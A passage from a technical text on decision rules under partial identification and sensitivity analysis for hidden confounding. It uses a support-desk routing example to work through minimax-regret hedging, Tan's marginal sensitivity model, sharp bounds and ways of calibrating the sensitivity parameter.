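Allowing for confounding and deciding separately for each group can together lead to a worse decision than either precaution alone. An analyst who assumes there is no confounding and estimates the effect separately for each group correctly recommends the action to everyone. So does an analyst who allows for confounding but makes one decision for the whole population. With Cui's probabilities, the instrument bounds the average effect between −29.8 and +30.2 points, and this second analyst, using minimax regret,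 chooses the action because the upper bound is slightly further from zero. An analyst who does both gets bounds of −29.3 to +30.7 in one group and −30.2 to +29.8 in the other, and so, using the same rule, wrongly withholds the action from the second group.

Cui concludes that accounting too heavily for confounding can harm a subgroup, but the harm here seems to have a less surprising explanation. All three intervals are about 60 points wide and almost centred on zero, so they contain almost no information about which action is better. The decision for the whole population was correct only by luck, with a margin of 0.2 points. Splitting would have given the action to about 51% of one group and 50% of the other. The average loss would have been nearly the same as under the group-by-group decision, but spread over both groups instead of falling on one.

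Cui advises starting with a standard analysis that assumes no hidden confounding and departing from it only where the bounds exclude zero. In data on 3,010 young men, a standard analysis recommended education beyond high school to 2,106 as a way to raise earnings. Checking it against bounds from an instrument changed the recommendation for only a small minority. This procedure is max-min gain with the standard analysis as the baseline. It stops wide intervals from overturning good decisions, but it also leaves a bad decision in place when hidden confounding has biased the standard analysis for a group and that group's interval contains zero.

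## Minimax-regret choice from a limited sample

The previous section treated every bound as exact. In practice, analysts estimate bounds from a sample, and in a small trial the estimates can be far off by chance. Analysts then have to choose a *decision rule*, which fixes in advance what share of people will get a new policy for each estimate the data might produce. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) work out what the usual criteria recommend in this setting.

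### Borrowing evidence from another country

In the main example, adapted from Ishihara and Kitagawa, a government is considering a policy that nobody has tried in its own country. Let μ₀ be the policy's effect at home, measured against a status quo worth 0, and let μ₁ be its effect in the most similar country that has run a trial. The trial's estimate, Y₁, is normally distributed around μ₁ with a known standard error σ₁.

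The government links the two effects by assuming that effects in any two countries differ by at most C times the distance between the countries, where distance measures how much their background characteristics differ. In the example, C is 2.5 and the distance is 7.5, so μ₀ lies within k = 18.75 points of μ₁. The standard error σ₁ is 3.9. A larger trial would reduce σ₁ but would not change k.

The general framework allows any number of normally distributed signals with known variances, and requires the payoff to change in proportion to the share of people who get the policy. For a rule d, let E[d] be that share averaged over the samples the trial might have produced. The rule's expected regret is μ₀(1 − E[d]) if the policy would help and −μ₀E[d] if it would harm. The minimax-regret rule is now the one with the smallest maximum expected regret.

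### Every rule is admissible

A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. This is normally a weak but useful test. Karlin and Rubin showed in 1956 that when a single normal estimate measures the effect itself, the only admissible rules are threshold rules, which adopt the policy for everyone once the estimate exceeds a fixed number. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification every rule is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only when the foreign trial went badly.

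To prove that no rule dominates d, suppose a rule d′ did, and take any value of μ₁ for which μ₀ could be positive or negative. If d′ gave the policy to more people on average than d, it would do worse when μ₀ is negative. If it gave the policy to fewer, it would do worse when μ₀ is positive. So the two averages must be equal for every such μ₁. Normal distributions are *complete*, which implies that two rules with equal averages over a whole range of means must agree for essentially every estimate. The two rules are therefore the same, so d′ does not dominate d.

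The theorem requires a range of signal means for which the effect could have either sign, and it relies on a version of completeness. If the noise were instead uniform between −1 and 1, and μ₀ lay within 1 of μ₁, an estimate above 2 would prove that the policy helps, so always flipping a coin would be worse than flipping one only for estimates between −2 and 2. With normal noise, admissibility does not distinguish sensible caution from foolish caution, and it gives no reason for or against penalising actions with little data.

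### Maximin keeps the status quo

Suppose that the new policy is no better than the status quo in some possible states, and that the status quo's lowest value in those states is also its lowest value overall. The second theorem shows that keeping the status quo whatever the data show is then a maximin choice. No rule can beat the status quo in those states, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest value there. Never adopting the policy guarantees exactly that value.

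The example meets both conditions because the status quo is always worth 0. The maximin rule would reject the policy even if the estimate were 100, more than 20 standard errors above the point where the estimated bounds exclude zero. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is usually maximin, as with the methods for analysing the desk's log.

### Where hedging starts

Minimax regret does use the data, in a way that depends on the size of k relative to σ₁. If μ₁ is 0, the effect at home could be 18.75 or −18.75, and the trial's estimates would have the same distribution either way. This is the earlier problem of splitting requests, with those two values as the bounds, so every rule has a maximum regret of at least 9.375, however large the trial is.

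To reach that floor, a rule must have an average share E[d] of 1/2 when μ₁ is 0, and its regret must not exceed 9.375 at any other μ₁. The policy could be worth as much as k + μ₁, so the largest regret from adopting too little is (k + μ₁)(1 − E[d]). At μ₁ = 0, the slope of this expression is 1/2 minus k times the slope of E[d]. Unless this slope is zero, regret rises above the floor on one side of μ₁ = 0. The average share must therefore grow at exactly 1/(2k) as μ₁ passes zero, which is 2.7 percentage points for each point of μ₁.

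The obvious rule of adopting the policy for everyone when Y₁ is positive reacts too strongly to Y₁. The share of people who get the policy, averaged over samples, is Φ(μ₁/σ₁), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Near μ₁ = 0, this share grows by 10.2 percentage points for each point of μ₁. If μ₁ were −4, the rule would adopt the policy in only 15% of samples, although the policy might be worth 14.75 at home. The rule's maximum regret is about 12.5.

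The slope of the obvious rule, 1/(σ₁√(2π)), equals the required 1/(2k) when k = √(π/2) × σ₁, which is 4.89 in the example. If k is larger than this, the government should hedge for some estimates, either by giving the policy to only some people or by drawing lots. Here k is 18.75, far above 4.89, so the government should hedge.

Below 4.89, there is a unique optimal rule. It adds up the countries' estimates, with more weight on near countries and precise trials, and adopts the policy for everyone if the total is positive and for no one if it is negative. For a single trial, Qiu and Stoye (2026) point out in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* that this is the same rule as if k were zero, so a small enough identification problem does not change the choice.

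The third theorem covers the wide case more generally. The set of possible states must be convex, and symmetric in that reversing every effect in a possible state gives another possible state. The effect and the signals' means must be linear in the state. There must also be an optimal rule that depends on one weighted sum of the signals, called the *index*, averages one half when every signal mean is zero, and has its largest regret there. The upper bound on the effect must be higher at some nonzero signal mean than at zero, and at zero it must be large enough relative to the noise. Under these conditions, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and any of them that never decreases as the index rises must randomise for some data.

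The theorem needs the non-decreasing condition because a rule could otherwise randomize using the sixth decimal place of the estimate. Such a rule would not use an explicit lottery and could have almost the same regret as one that does, but it would be hard to defend to the public.

### Two optimal rules

Stoye found one solution in 2012, for the case where an experiment's participants may differ from the people the policy is for. His solution gives the policy to a share Φ(Y₁/s) of those people, where s = √(2k²/π − σ₁²), or 14.44 in the example. This is the same as adding artificial noise with standard deviation s to the estimate and adopting the policy if the result is positive. The noise lowers the slope at zero to the required 1/(2k).

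Montiel Olea and colleagues add a second rule. It gives the policy to nobody if the estimate is below −ρ\*, to everyone if it is above ρ\*, and to a share (Y₁ + ρ\*)/(2ρ\*) in between. The slope condition determines ρ\*:

ρ\* = 18.75 × (2Φ(ρ\*/3.9) − 1).

The positive solution is 18.75 to two decimal places. In the paper's statement of this result, the last factor is 1 − 2Φ(ρ\*/σ₁), which is negative for any positive ρ\*. A minus sign is evidently missing inside Φ, because the equation in the proof is correct.

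If the estimate is 15, the linear rule gives the policy to 33.75/37.5 = 90% of people, and the smooth rule gives it to Φ(15/14.44) = 85%. Both have a maximum regret of 9.375. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, so an optimal rule exists for every share between 85% and 90%.

With an estimate of 15, the estimated bounds on the effect at home are −3.75 and 33.75, and the formula for exact bounds, U/(U − L), gives 90%, the same as the linear rule. Treating the estimated bounds as exact is therefore nearly optimal here. With a noisier trial, ρ\* would be noticeably smaller than k and the line would be steeper.

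The example also includes a second foreign trial, which shows a weakness of the criterion. The second country is only slightly farther away, at 7.9, and its estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4, but neither rule uses it. The nearest country alone determines the floor of 9.375, and once a rule reaches that floor, reducing regret in other states does not make it any better by the minimax-regret criterion. A government that had paid for both trials would reasonably want to use both.

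### Choosing among the optimal rules

To compare rules with the same maximum regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate *profiled regret*. They hold a chosen quantity fixed, here μ₁, and find the largest expected regret over all values of μ₀ that remain possible. The formulas above give these figures for the example:

| Rule | μ₁ = 0 | μ₁ = 4 | μ₁ = 15 | μ₁ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.4 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
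| Smooth | 9.4 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Everyone if Y₁ is positive | 9.4 | 12.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Always half | 9.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 24.4 |

The linear rule does at least as well as the smooth one at every μ₁, and this has been proved for a large range of k and σ₁. When k is just above the point where hedging starts, the smooth rule can be better for small non-zero values of μ₁. Even if the government knew that μ₁ was 15, the best split would have a maximum regret of 3.4, so sampling error adds only about 0.3 to the linear rule's maximum regret.

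The linear rule also hedges less often. It splits people only when the estimate is between −18.75 and 18.75, where the estimated bounds contain zero. The smooth rule always splits them, and even with an estimate of 40 it would withhold the policy from 0.3% of people. The fourth theorem shows that the linear rule has the narrowest hedging range of any optimal rule that depends on the index, treats positive and negative values symmetrically and changes fastest near zero. When μ₁ is 0, all such rules must have the same average slope, and estimates near zero are the most likely. A rule that went from giving the policy to nobody to giving it to everyone over a narrower range would therefore have too steep an average slope.

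These are good reasons to prefer the linear rule, but neither follows from minimax regret. One is a dislike of splitting people, and the other depends on which quantity is held fixed, a choice the paper leaves to the researcher.

### How the solutions were found, and where they apply

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) extends Stoye's solution to many signals and to unknowns as complex as a whole curve. The method solves the problem as if the only possible states were those on the line between two opposite states, then looks for the pair that makes this problem hardest. Let ω(ε) be the largest effect possible when the signals' means are within ε of zero. The hardest pair maximises ω(ε)Φ(−ε/σ), because a larger ε allows larger effects but makes the two states easier to tell apart.

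In the country example, ω(ε) is 18.75 + ε, and the maximum is at ε = 0, where the trial cannot distinguish the two states. Any rule with an average share of one half solves this two-state problem. Many of these rules fail in other states, but more than one succeeds in every state, so the criterion has several solutions.

Yata applies the method to a programme that built schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso, chosen by a score. He asks whether to extend it to the top-scoring 20% of the villages that missed the cutoff. The data show the programme's effect only near the cutoff, so the answer depends on the assumed limit on how fast enrolment can change with the score. Across the range of limits Yata considers plausible, the expansion is not cost-effective under the rule.

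Qiu and Stoye ask whether Colombia should have raised the ability score that students need for a college subsidy, and the answer depends on the assumed limit on how fast the subsidy's effect changes with ability. The estimates suggest that an increase would have caused a loss of about $6,350 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,115. Across three possible increases and three limits, the linear rule rejects the increase outright in five of the nine cases and adopts it with a probability between 6% and 24% in the other four. The estimated loss is almost the same in all nine cases, so these differences come from the width of the bounds. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that their choice of limits is ad hoc.

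All these solutions assume normal signals, usually because estimates from large samples are approximately normal. But as the sample grows, the noise disappears while the bounds stay equally wide. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that too many rules then become optimal in the limit. They let the bounds shrink at the same rate as the standard error, so that both still matter, and recover the normal model as an approximation. When the sample is so large that sampling noise is negligible, they recommend putting the estimates into the formula for exact bounds.

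The support desk is in that position. Without assumptions, the interval for the effect of passing a request to a person extends 50 points either side of its midpoint. With 10,000 requests, the midpoint's standard error is 0.5 points, so hedging starts once the interval's half-width exceeds about 0.6 points. The sample would have to shrink to one or two requests before sampling error mattered more than identification, so the 54% split still applies.

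### Other ways to measure regret

Minimax regret first averages regret over samples and then takes the maximum over states. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, first take the largest regret over the identified set and then use the data to learn where that set lies. This amounts to letting an imaginary opponent choose the effect after seeing the recommendation, so chance variation in the sample no longer works as a hedge. Their approach works in realistic problems where nobody can derive an exact finite-sample rule. They choose among whole actions, and with an estimate of 15 the government would adopt the policy for everyone, because adopting it could lose about 4 points and rejecting it about 34.

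Averaging also hides how much regret varies from sample to sample. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging, which penalises this variation. Their rule gives the policy to a share

e^(2at)/(1 + e^(2at)), with t = Y₁/σ₁,

where a falls from 1.23 towards 0 as k grows relative to σ₁. This rule always hedges. Even if k were zero, an estimate one standard error above zero would lead to a share of 92%. In the country example a is about 0.21, and an estimate of 15 gives 83%.

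A government might also have some beliefs but not a full prior. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use one prior for μ₁ and allow any belief about where μ₀ lies within its bounds. For simplicity, their prior puts equal probability on two opposite values of μ₁. If these are 7.5 and −7.5, the only rule that minimises the government's largest expected regret after seeing the data gives the policy to 70% of people when the estimate is positive and 30% when it is negative.

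If the government instead judges whole rules before seeing the data, infinitely many are optimal. One of them gives the policy to 71% or 29%. These shares are slightly more extreme, to allow for estimates with the wrong sign. With a single complete prior, the government would make the same choice whether it judged before or after seeing the data. The after-the-data rule treats an estimate of 1 the same as an estimate of 40 because the prior allows only two values of μ₁. This is a good reason not to use so crude a prior in practice.

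### Does minimax regret give one answer?

In the country example, minimax regret gives a single answer only if k is at most √(π/2) times the standard error. A larger trial makes this less likely, because it reduces the standard error and leaves k unchanged. When k is larger, the criterion still rules out many options, including always applying the policy to half the people and adopting it for everyone whenever the estimate is positive. But the government must still choose a share between 85% and 90%, and someone who prefers another measure of regret can defend a share outside that range.

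The choice of C matters more than the choice between the two rules. At an estimate of 15, the linear rule would give the policy to everyone if C were 2 instead of 2.5, and to 70% of people if C were 5. The foreign trials cannot show how different the home country is, so the government has to justify C with other evidence.

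## Limits on the strength of hidden confounding

If the manager assumes nothing about how the staff chose, sending every request to a person instead of the system could lower the support desk's resolution rate by as much as 46 points or raise it by as much as 54. If there is no hidden confounding, the effect is exactly 20 points. A *sensitivity model* gives answers between these two by allowing for hidden confounders but assuming a limit on how strongly they influenced the choice of action. The analyst calculates the bounds on the effect for a range of values of that limit.

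The idea comes from the debate about smoking. In 1958 Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. A year later Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, if smoking had no effect, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (reported in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Few people found that plausible, so the case against smoking grew stronger although nobody had ruled out hidden confounders.

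### Rosenbaum's model and Tan's model

Paul Rosenbaum proposed a general version in 1987. His model assumes that when two cases look the same in the log but differ in some hidden fact, their odds of receiving the action differ by at most a factor of Γ.

Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model*, from 2006, compares each case with the average of similar cases instead. Let e(x) be the logged probability of the action, meaning the share of cases with logged facts x that received it. Let e(x, u) be the probability for cases that also have the hidden fact u. The model assumes that

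1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

The *sensitivity parameter* Λ therefore limits how much a hidden confounder can change the odds of an action. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and an unlimited Λ gives the no-assumption bounds. At the desk, staff passed 40% of requests to people, odds of 2 to 3. With Λ = 2, the odds for any particular kind of request must lie between 1 to 3 and 4 to 3, so staff passed on between 25% and 57% of each kind. With Λ = 3, the range is 18% to 67%.

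Neither model limits how strongly the hidden fact affects the result. A customer's tone of voice could completely determine whether a person resolves the request, as long as it changed the staff's odds by no more than the stated factor.

The two parameters are on different scales. In the earlier story about clear and muddled requests, staff passed on 3,200 of the 5,600 clear ones, odds of 4 to 3, and 800 of the 4,400 muddled ones, odds of 2 to 9. The first is twice the overall odds of 2 to 3, and the second is a third of them, so Λ is 3. The odds for clear requests are six times the odds for muddled ones, so Γ is 6. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that a limit of Γ in Rosenbaum's model implies the same limit in Tan's. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues prove that a limit of Λ in Tan's model implies only a limit of Λ² in Rosenbaum's. Many papers write Γ for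 both parameters, so a reported value of 2 can refer to either.

Rosenbaum designed his model for studies that match treated and untreated cases in pairs. Tan's model suits methods that reweight the whole log, which are more common in machine learning. The rest of this section uses Tan's model.

### From odds to weights

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses each logged case to represent similar cases that received another action, as well as itself. If staff passed 40% of 10,000 requests to a person at random, each of those 4,000 requests would count as 1/0.4 = 2.5 requests, and together they would represent all 10,000. With hidden confounding, the correct weight for a case is 1/e(x, u), which nobody can calculate from the log because it does not record u.

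Tan's model limits it, however. Turning the odds upside down gives (1 − e(x, u))/e(x, u), which equals 1/e(x, u) − 1. The model keeps this within a factor Λ of 1/e − 1, where e is the logged probability of the action. Adding 1 gives the range of possible weights:

1 + (1/e − 1)/Λ ≤ 1/e(x, u) ≤ 1 + Λ(1/e − 1).

With Λ = 2, each request that a person handled can stand for between 1.75 and 4 requests. These weights must still average 2.5, because the 4,000 handled requests together represent 10,000.

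The lowest possible resolution rate for people comes from giving their 400 failures the largest weight, 4. The failures then stand for 1,600 requests and the successes for the other 8,400, so people would have resolved at least 84% of all requests. With the smallest weight, the failures stand for 700 requests, so people would have resolved at most 93%. The system's weights run from 1.33 to 2.33, so its 1,800 failures stand for between 2,400 and 4,200 requests, and it would have resolved between 58% and 76%.

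People therefore do at least 8 points better than the system, even in the worst case. The last column below applies the minimax-regret formula for exact bounds.

| Λ | System, E[Y(0)] | Person, E[Y(1)] | Effect of a person | Minimax-regret share to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.13 to 0.28 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.08 to 0.35 | 100% |
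| 3 | 0.51 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0 to 0.43 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.95 | −0.14 to 0.47 | 78% |
| No limit | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.96 | −0.46 to 0.54 | 54% |

The ranges meet at 0.78 when Λ is 3. This value of Λ is the *breakdown point*, the smallest amount of hidden confounding at which we can no longer conclude that people do better. In the story about clear and muddled requests, which is one possibility at Λ = 3, people and the system both resolve 78% of requests.

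The manager's choice does not necessarily change as soon as the conclusion fails. At Λ = 5, a manager using minimax regret would still send 78% of requests to people. A manager using the same rule who could not split the requests would send them all to people at every value of Λ. A manager using maximin would switch to the system only when Λ reached about 8.4.

### What sharp bounds add

Suppose the analyst drops the requirement that people's weights average 2.5 and only rescales the resulting weights. The worst case still gives the 400 failures the largest weight, but it now gives all 3,600 successes the smallest, 1.75. The successes then stand for 6,300 requests and the failures for 1,600, so the lower bound falls from 84% to 6,300/7,900, or 80%. The same shortcut raises the system's upper bound from 76% to just over 80%. The two ranges now overlap at Λ = 2, and the apparent breakdown point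 drops from 3 to slightly under 2. A manager would wrongly conclude that fairly mild confounding could explain the difference seen in the log.

Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that Zhao and colleagues' method takes this shortcut. The loss can be much larger when the log contains informative facts about each case. In one of their examples, a coin flip decides the treatment and a logged fact x predicts the outcome. The shortcut allows a treatment probability of one third when x is negative and two thirds when it is positive. Those probabilities satisfy the odds limit for Λ = 2, but they cannot be correct because the probability in the log is one half in both groups. The sharp bounds on the average treated outcome are −0.27 and 0.27. The shortcut's interval is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the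 standard deviation of x, so its width grows without limit as σ increases.

Sharp bounds require the weights to average 1/e in every kind of situation, which can mean infinitely many constraints. Dorn and Guo show that a single quantile of the outcome in each situation is enough. For the lower bound, cases in the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes get the largest weight and all others get the smallest. The average weight is then

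1 + (1/e − 1) × [Λ × 1/(Λ + 1) + (1/Λ) × Λ/(Λ + 1)] = 1 + (1/e − 1) = 1/e,

as it should be. With Λ = 2 the cut-off is the worst third, whatever the value of e. At the desk, the worst third of the requests that people handled consists of all the failures and some of the successes, which gives the 84% again.

To use this result, an analyst has to estimate the quantiles. Dorn and Guo prove that in large samples poor estimates make the bounds too wide, never too narrow, though their proof covers only continuous outcomes. They also show that when outcomes are normally distributed and Λ = 2, hidden confounding can move the average effect by at most 0.55 standard deviations of the variation the logged facts leave unexplained. A log that predicts outcomes well therefore gives narrower bounds and more robust conclusions for the same Λ.

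The lowest effect in the table subtracts the system's highest rate from people's lowest rate. Because the staff made a single set of choices, both rates can be true at once only if the same hidden facts explain them. Dorn and Guo prove that this is always possible in Tan's model. At the desk with Λ = 2, suppose that 1,800 of the system's requests and 600 of people's were awkward. The system fails on every awkward request, people fail on two thirds of them, and both resolve everything else. This reproduces the log. The odds that staff passed on an awkward request were 1 to 3, half the overall odds, as the limit allows. The system would have resolved 76% of all requests and people 84%, so the 8-point effect can occur. Rosenbaum's model has no such general result. Dorn and Guo note that earlier researchers needed an extra symmetry assumption to prove that their bounds on the effect were sharp.

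Sampling error widens all these bounds. Zhao and colleagues recalculate the bounds on many resampled copies of the log and report an interval meant to contain the whole identified set. The method works poorly when some actions are very rare. In a simulation with 200 cases and some action probabilities close to zero, intervals that should have missed 10% of the time missed up to 34%.

### Limiting average confounding

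Tan's model applies the same limit, Λ, to every case, so a few extreme cases can determine it. If the desk's staff always passed threatening messages to a person, the odds for those messages would be infinite and no finite Λ would be correct, even if the log contained only ten of them. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022) give a less artificial example in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*. If the logarithm of the odds rises in proportion to a hidden trait that follows a bell curve, the odds also have no upper limit, although few people are far from the average.

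A worst-case limit can therefore make mild confounding look severe. Suppose staff relied on private judgement for only a tenth of the desk's requests, and Λ is 6 for that tenth and 1 for the rest. If the log shows the same percentages in both parts, the effect is at least −20 points in the tenth and exactly 20 points elsewhere, so the overall effect is at least 16 points. Applying Λ = 6 to every request gives a lower bound of −20 points. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) directly limits the share of requests that are confounded, and setting that limit to one brings back the no-assumption bounds.

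Other models limit the average strength of confounding. Jin and colleagues average a measure of how far the odds ratio is from 1 within each kind of situation. This average is finite for the bell-curve trait. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, also average across situations. They limit the average square of the ratio e(x)/e(x, y) among cases that received the action, where y is the potential outcome. The ratio always averages 1 among these cases, so its average square measures how much it varies.

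In a simulated example, a hidden trait influences treatment more strongly as a recorded variable increases. Treatment probabilities range from 5% to 95%, so the worst-case parameter reaches 19, although confounding is much weaker for most people. The true average outcome is 0, and the average model gives a lower bound much closer to 0 than Tan's model does.

The improvement comes from differences between cases, so it disappears when there are none. The desk's log has a yes-or-no result and no other facts about each request, so limiting the average square to 1.04 gives people a lower bound of 84%, the same as Λ = 2. The number 1.04 is also much harder to discuss with the staff than a doubling of the odds. If the limit applies only on average over situations, it allows severe confounding in any one of them. That is acceptable for one decision about all requests but risky for a rule that treats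 legal complaints differently from password resets.

Huang and Pimentel (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds*, propose a parameter that is easier to interpret. It is an R², between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the variation in the correct weights that the estimated weights miss. Zhang and Zhao point out that the resulting bounds are not sharp. The method also needs estimated weights that vary from case to case, so it cannot help with the desk's log, where each person-handled request has the same estimated weight of 2.5.

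### Is Λ arbitrary?

Designers of offline reinforcement learning often subtract a *pessimism penalty* from an action's estimated value when there is little data on that action, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Critics can fairly say that Λ only replaces one unexplained number with another. The logged data are consistent with Λ = 1, and therefore with every larger value, so they cannot show which value is right. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that policymakers choose Λ according to their prior beliefs.

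A value of Λ is a claim about how people behaved, so others can question it. The manager can ask the staff whether they passed on any recognisable kind of request less than 18% or more than 67% of the time. If they correctly say no, Λ is at most 3 and people do at least as well as the system. Their answers could be wrong, since people often do not know what influenced them. The manager could not settle the size of a penalty for thin data by asking a similar question about the staff. Analysts have three main ways to check Λ against data.

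The most common way to set a limit on hidden confounding is to leave out logged variables. Jin, Xu and colleagues remove each logged variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. They assume that a hidden variable matters about as much as a logged one. Suppose the desk had recorded whether each customer was a business. If 40% were, and staff passed on 55% of businesses' requests and 30% of other customers' requests, leaving out this variable would change the estimated odds that a business's request was passed on from 1.22 to 0.67, a factor of 1.83. A hidden variable of the same strength would be well below the breakdown point of 3.

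This comparison makes Λ easier to picture but cannot show that it is large enough. Organisations log what is easy to log, and staff may react more strongly to something unlogged, such as a customer's tone, than to something logged, such as the type of account. There may also be several hidden facts. If two of them each changed the odds by a factor of 1.83 and their effects multiplied, the total would be 3.4, which is past the breakdown point. Huang and Pimentel criticise the worst-case parameter for depending on outliers, and the comparison has the same weakness because one unusual customer can set the largest change. Zhang and Zhao find that calibrating their average model with logged variables gives a more optimistic reading.

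A small randomised subset gives more direct evidence. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (2018) suggests that the gap between a trial and an observational estimate can indicate how strong the hidden confounding was. Zhao and colleagues give another example like hormone replacement therapy. A 1990 review of observational data found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer, but four years later a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene.

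Suppose the desk assigns 400 requests at random, half to people and half to the system, and people resolve 84% of theirs while the system resolves 76%. The smallest Λ whose bounds contain both rates is 2. But the 8-point difference has a 95% margin of error of almost 8 points, and lower bounds within that margin correspond to values of Λ from about 1.3 to 3.0. A trial this small gives little evidence about whether the true value is below the breakdown point.

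Even a very large trial would give only a minimum for Λ. In the earlier story about hard and easy requests, people would have resolved 92% of all requests and the system 60%. Values of Λ from 1.83 upwards fit those rates. The true value in the story is 2.67, because staff passed on easy requests at odds of 1 to 4. A hidden fact can influence the staff's choices more strongly than it influences the results, and then the trial reveals only part of its influence on the choices.

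If the trial is large and covers every kind of request, the manager can use its results directly and does not need Λ. Calibration is useful when the trial covers fewer kinds of request than the log, for example because it left out legal complaints. The manager then has to assume that hidden facts influenced the staff no more strongly in the omitted cases than in those the trial covered.

Jin, Xu and colleagues calibrate Λ in a related way for the National Job Training Partnership Act study, in which researchers randomised who was eligible for job training but not who took it. Random eligibility serves as an instrument and gives its own bounds on the effect. Jin, Xu and colleagues choose the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from Tan's model is no higher than the instrument's. Judged by the lower bound, the sensitivity analysis is then about as cautious as the instrumental analysis. But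 the instrument's lower bound is a worst case, so the chosen Λ does not measure how much confounding there was.

The third check uses a *negative control*, such as an outcome that the action could not have affected. If that outcome differs between actions, something else must explain the difference. Suppose 20% of the customers whose requests went to people had a power cut later that day, compared with 10% of those whose requests went to the system. Staff at the desk can't cause a power cut, but they may have heard about faults in some areas and passed on requests from customers there. Their odds of passing on a request from an affected customer were twice the overall odds, so a hidden fact of at least that strength influenced their choices.

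That does not show how much the hidden fact affected the resolution rate, because customers with power cuts may be no harder to help than others. Equal rates of power cuts in both groups would not have ruled out confounding by tone of voice, which is unrelated to power supplies. A negative control can detect only hidden facts that also affect the control outcome, and the analyst has to justify the claim that the action had no effect on that outcome.

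All three checks can show that a proposed Λ is too small or hard to believe, but none can show that it is large enough, so the choice of Λ remains partly a judgement.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

A breakdown point avoids part of the problem, because the analyst can calculate it without first choosing Λ. If the breakdown point is 3, the manager only has to judge whether the true Λ is above or below 3. A breakdown point far from any plausible Λ, such as Cornfield's nine, can settle the question without a precise limit, but a breakdown point of 3 does not settle it for a desk where staff used a lot of private judgement.

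Diegert, Masten and Poirier measure the breakdown point against the logged facts. Montiel Olea and colleagues restate their result for a regression of the outcome on the action and the logged facts, assuming that the action has the same effect on everyone. The true effect lies within k of the regression's estimate, where

k = √[(V_Y/V_A) × r²R²/(1 − R² − r²)].

Here R² is the share of the variation in the action that the logged facts explain. V_A is the variance of the action that the logged facts leave unexplained, and V_Y is the variance of the outcome that the logged facts and the action together leave unexplained. The sensitivity parameter r is the influence of hidden facts on the action relative to that of the logged facts. Once r² reaches 1 − R², k is infinite. The conclusion breaks down when k is as large as the estimate.

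Suppose the facts in the desk's log had explained 10% of the variation in the staff's choices, and the estimated effect was still 20 points. With V_Y at about 0.16, the breakdown point is r = 0.56, so hidden facts just over half as influential as the logged ones could overturn the conclusion. If the logged facts had explained 30% of the variation, with nothing else changed, the breakdown point would be only 0.29. The conclusion looks more fragile on this scale because the same hidden influence is smaller relative to logged facts that explain more. A breakdown point for r therefore means little without a description of what the log contains.

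Montiel Olea and colleagues also define a breakdown point for the decision. They ask how large k can be before minimax regret requires hedging. With the linear rule from the previous section, the answer for a positive estimate b with standard error σ is

k = b/(2Φ(b/σ) − 1).

The usual breakdown point is k = b. Under minimax regret, the breakdown point is higher, which leaves room for more confounding when the estimate is uncertain. For an estimate one standard error above zero, it is 1.46 standard errors instead of 1. For an estimate three standard errors above zero, the two are almost equal, at 3.01 and 3.

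This is not extra evidence that the policy works, because chance variation in a noisy estimate already provides some of the hedging. The decision breakdown point also depends on the rule. With the smooth rule, it is 1.25 standard errors whatever the estimate. At the desk, the 20-point difference is about 26 standard errors, so the linear rule's decision breakdown point is practically the same as the usual breakdown point.

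### Putting a prior on the limit

An analyst could instead combine the available opinions into a prior distribution over Λ, but the result depends heavily on the prior, and the logged data cannot show which prior is better. If every value of Λ between 1 and 5 is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that Λ is below the desk's breakdown point. If every value of its logarithm over the same range is equally likely, the chance is 68%. If every value of Λ between 1 and 10 is equally likely, the chance is 22%.

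Even with a prior on Λ, each value of Λ allows a range of possible effects, so the analyst needs a second prior over that range to get a single distribution. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), which studies how a treatment works through intermediate steps, handles a similar problem by drawing the unknown bias from a uniform or beta distribution between calibrated limits. The result looks like an ordinary probability statement, but it depends partly on the chosen distribution.

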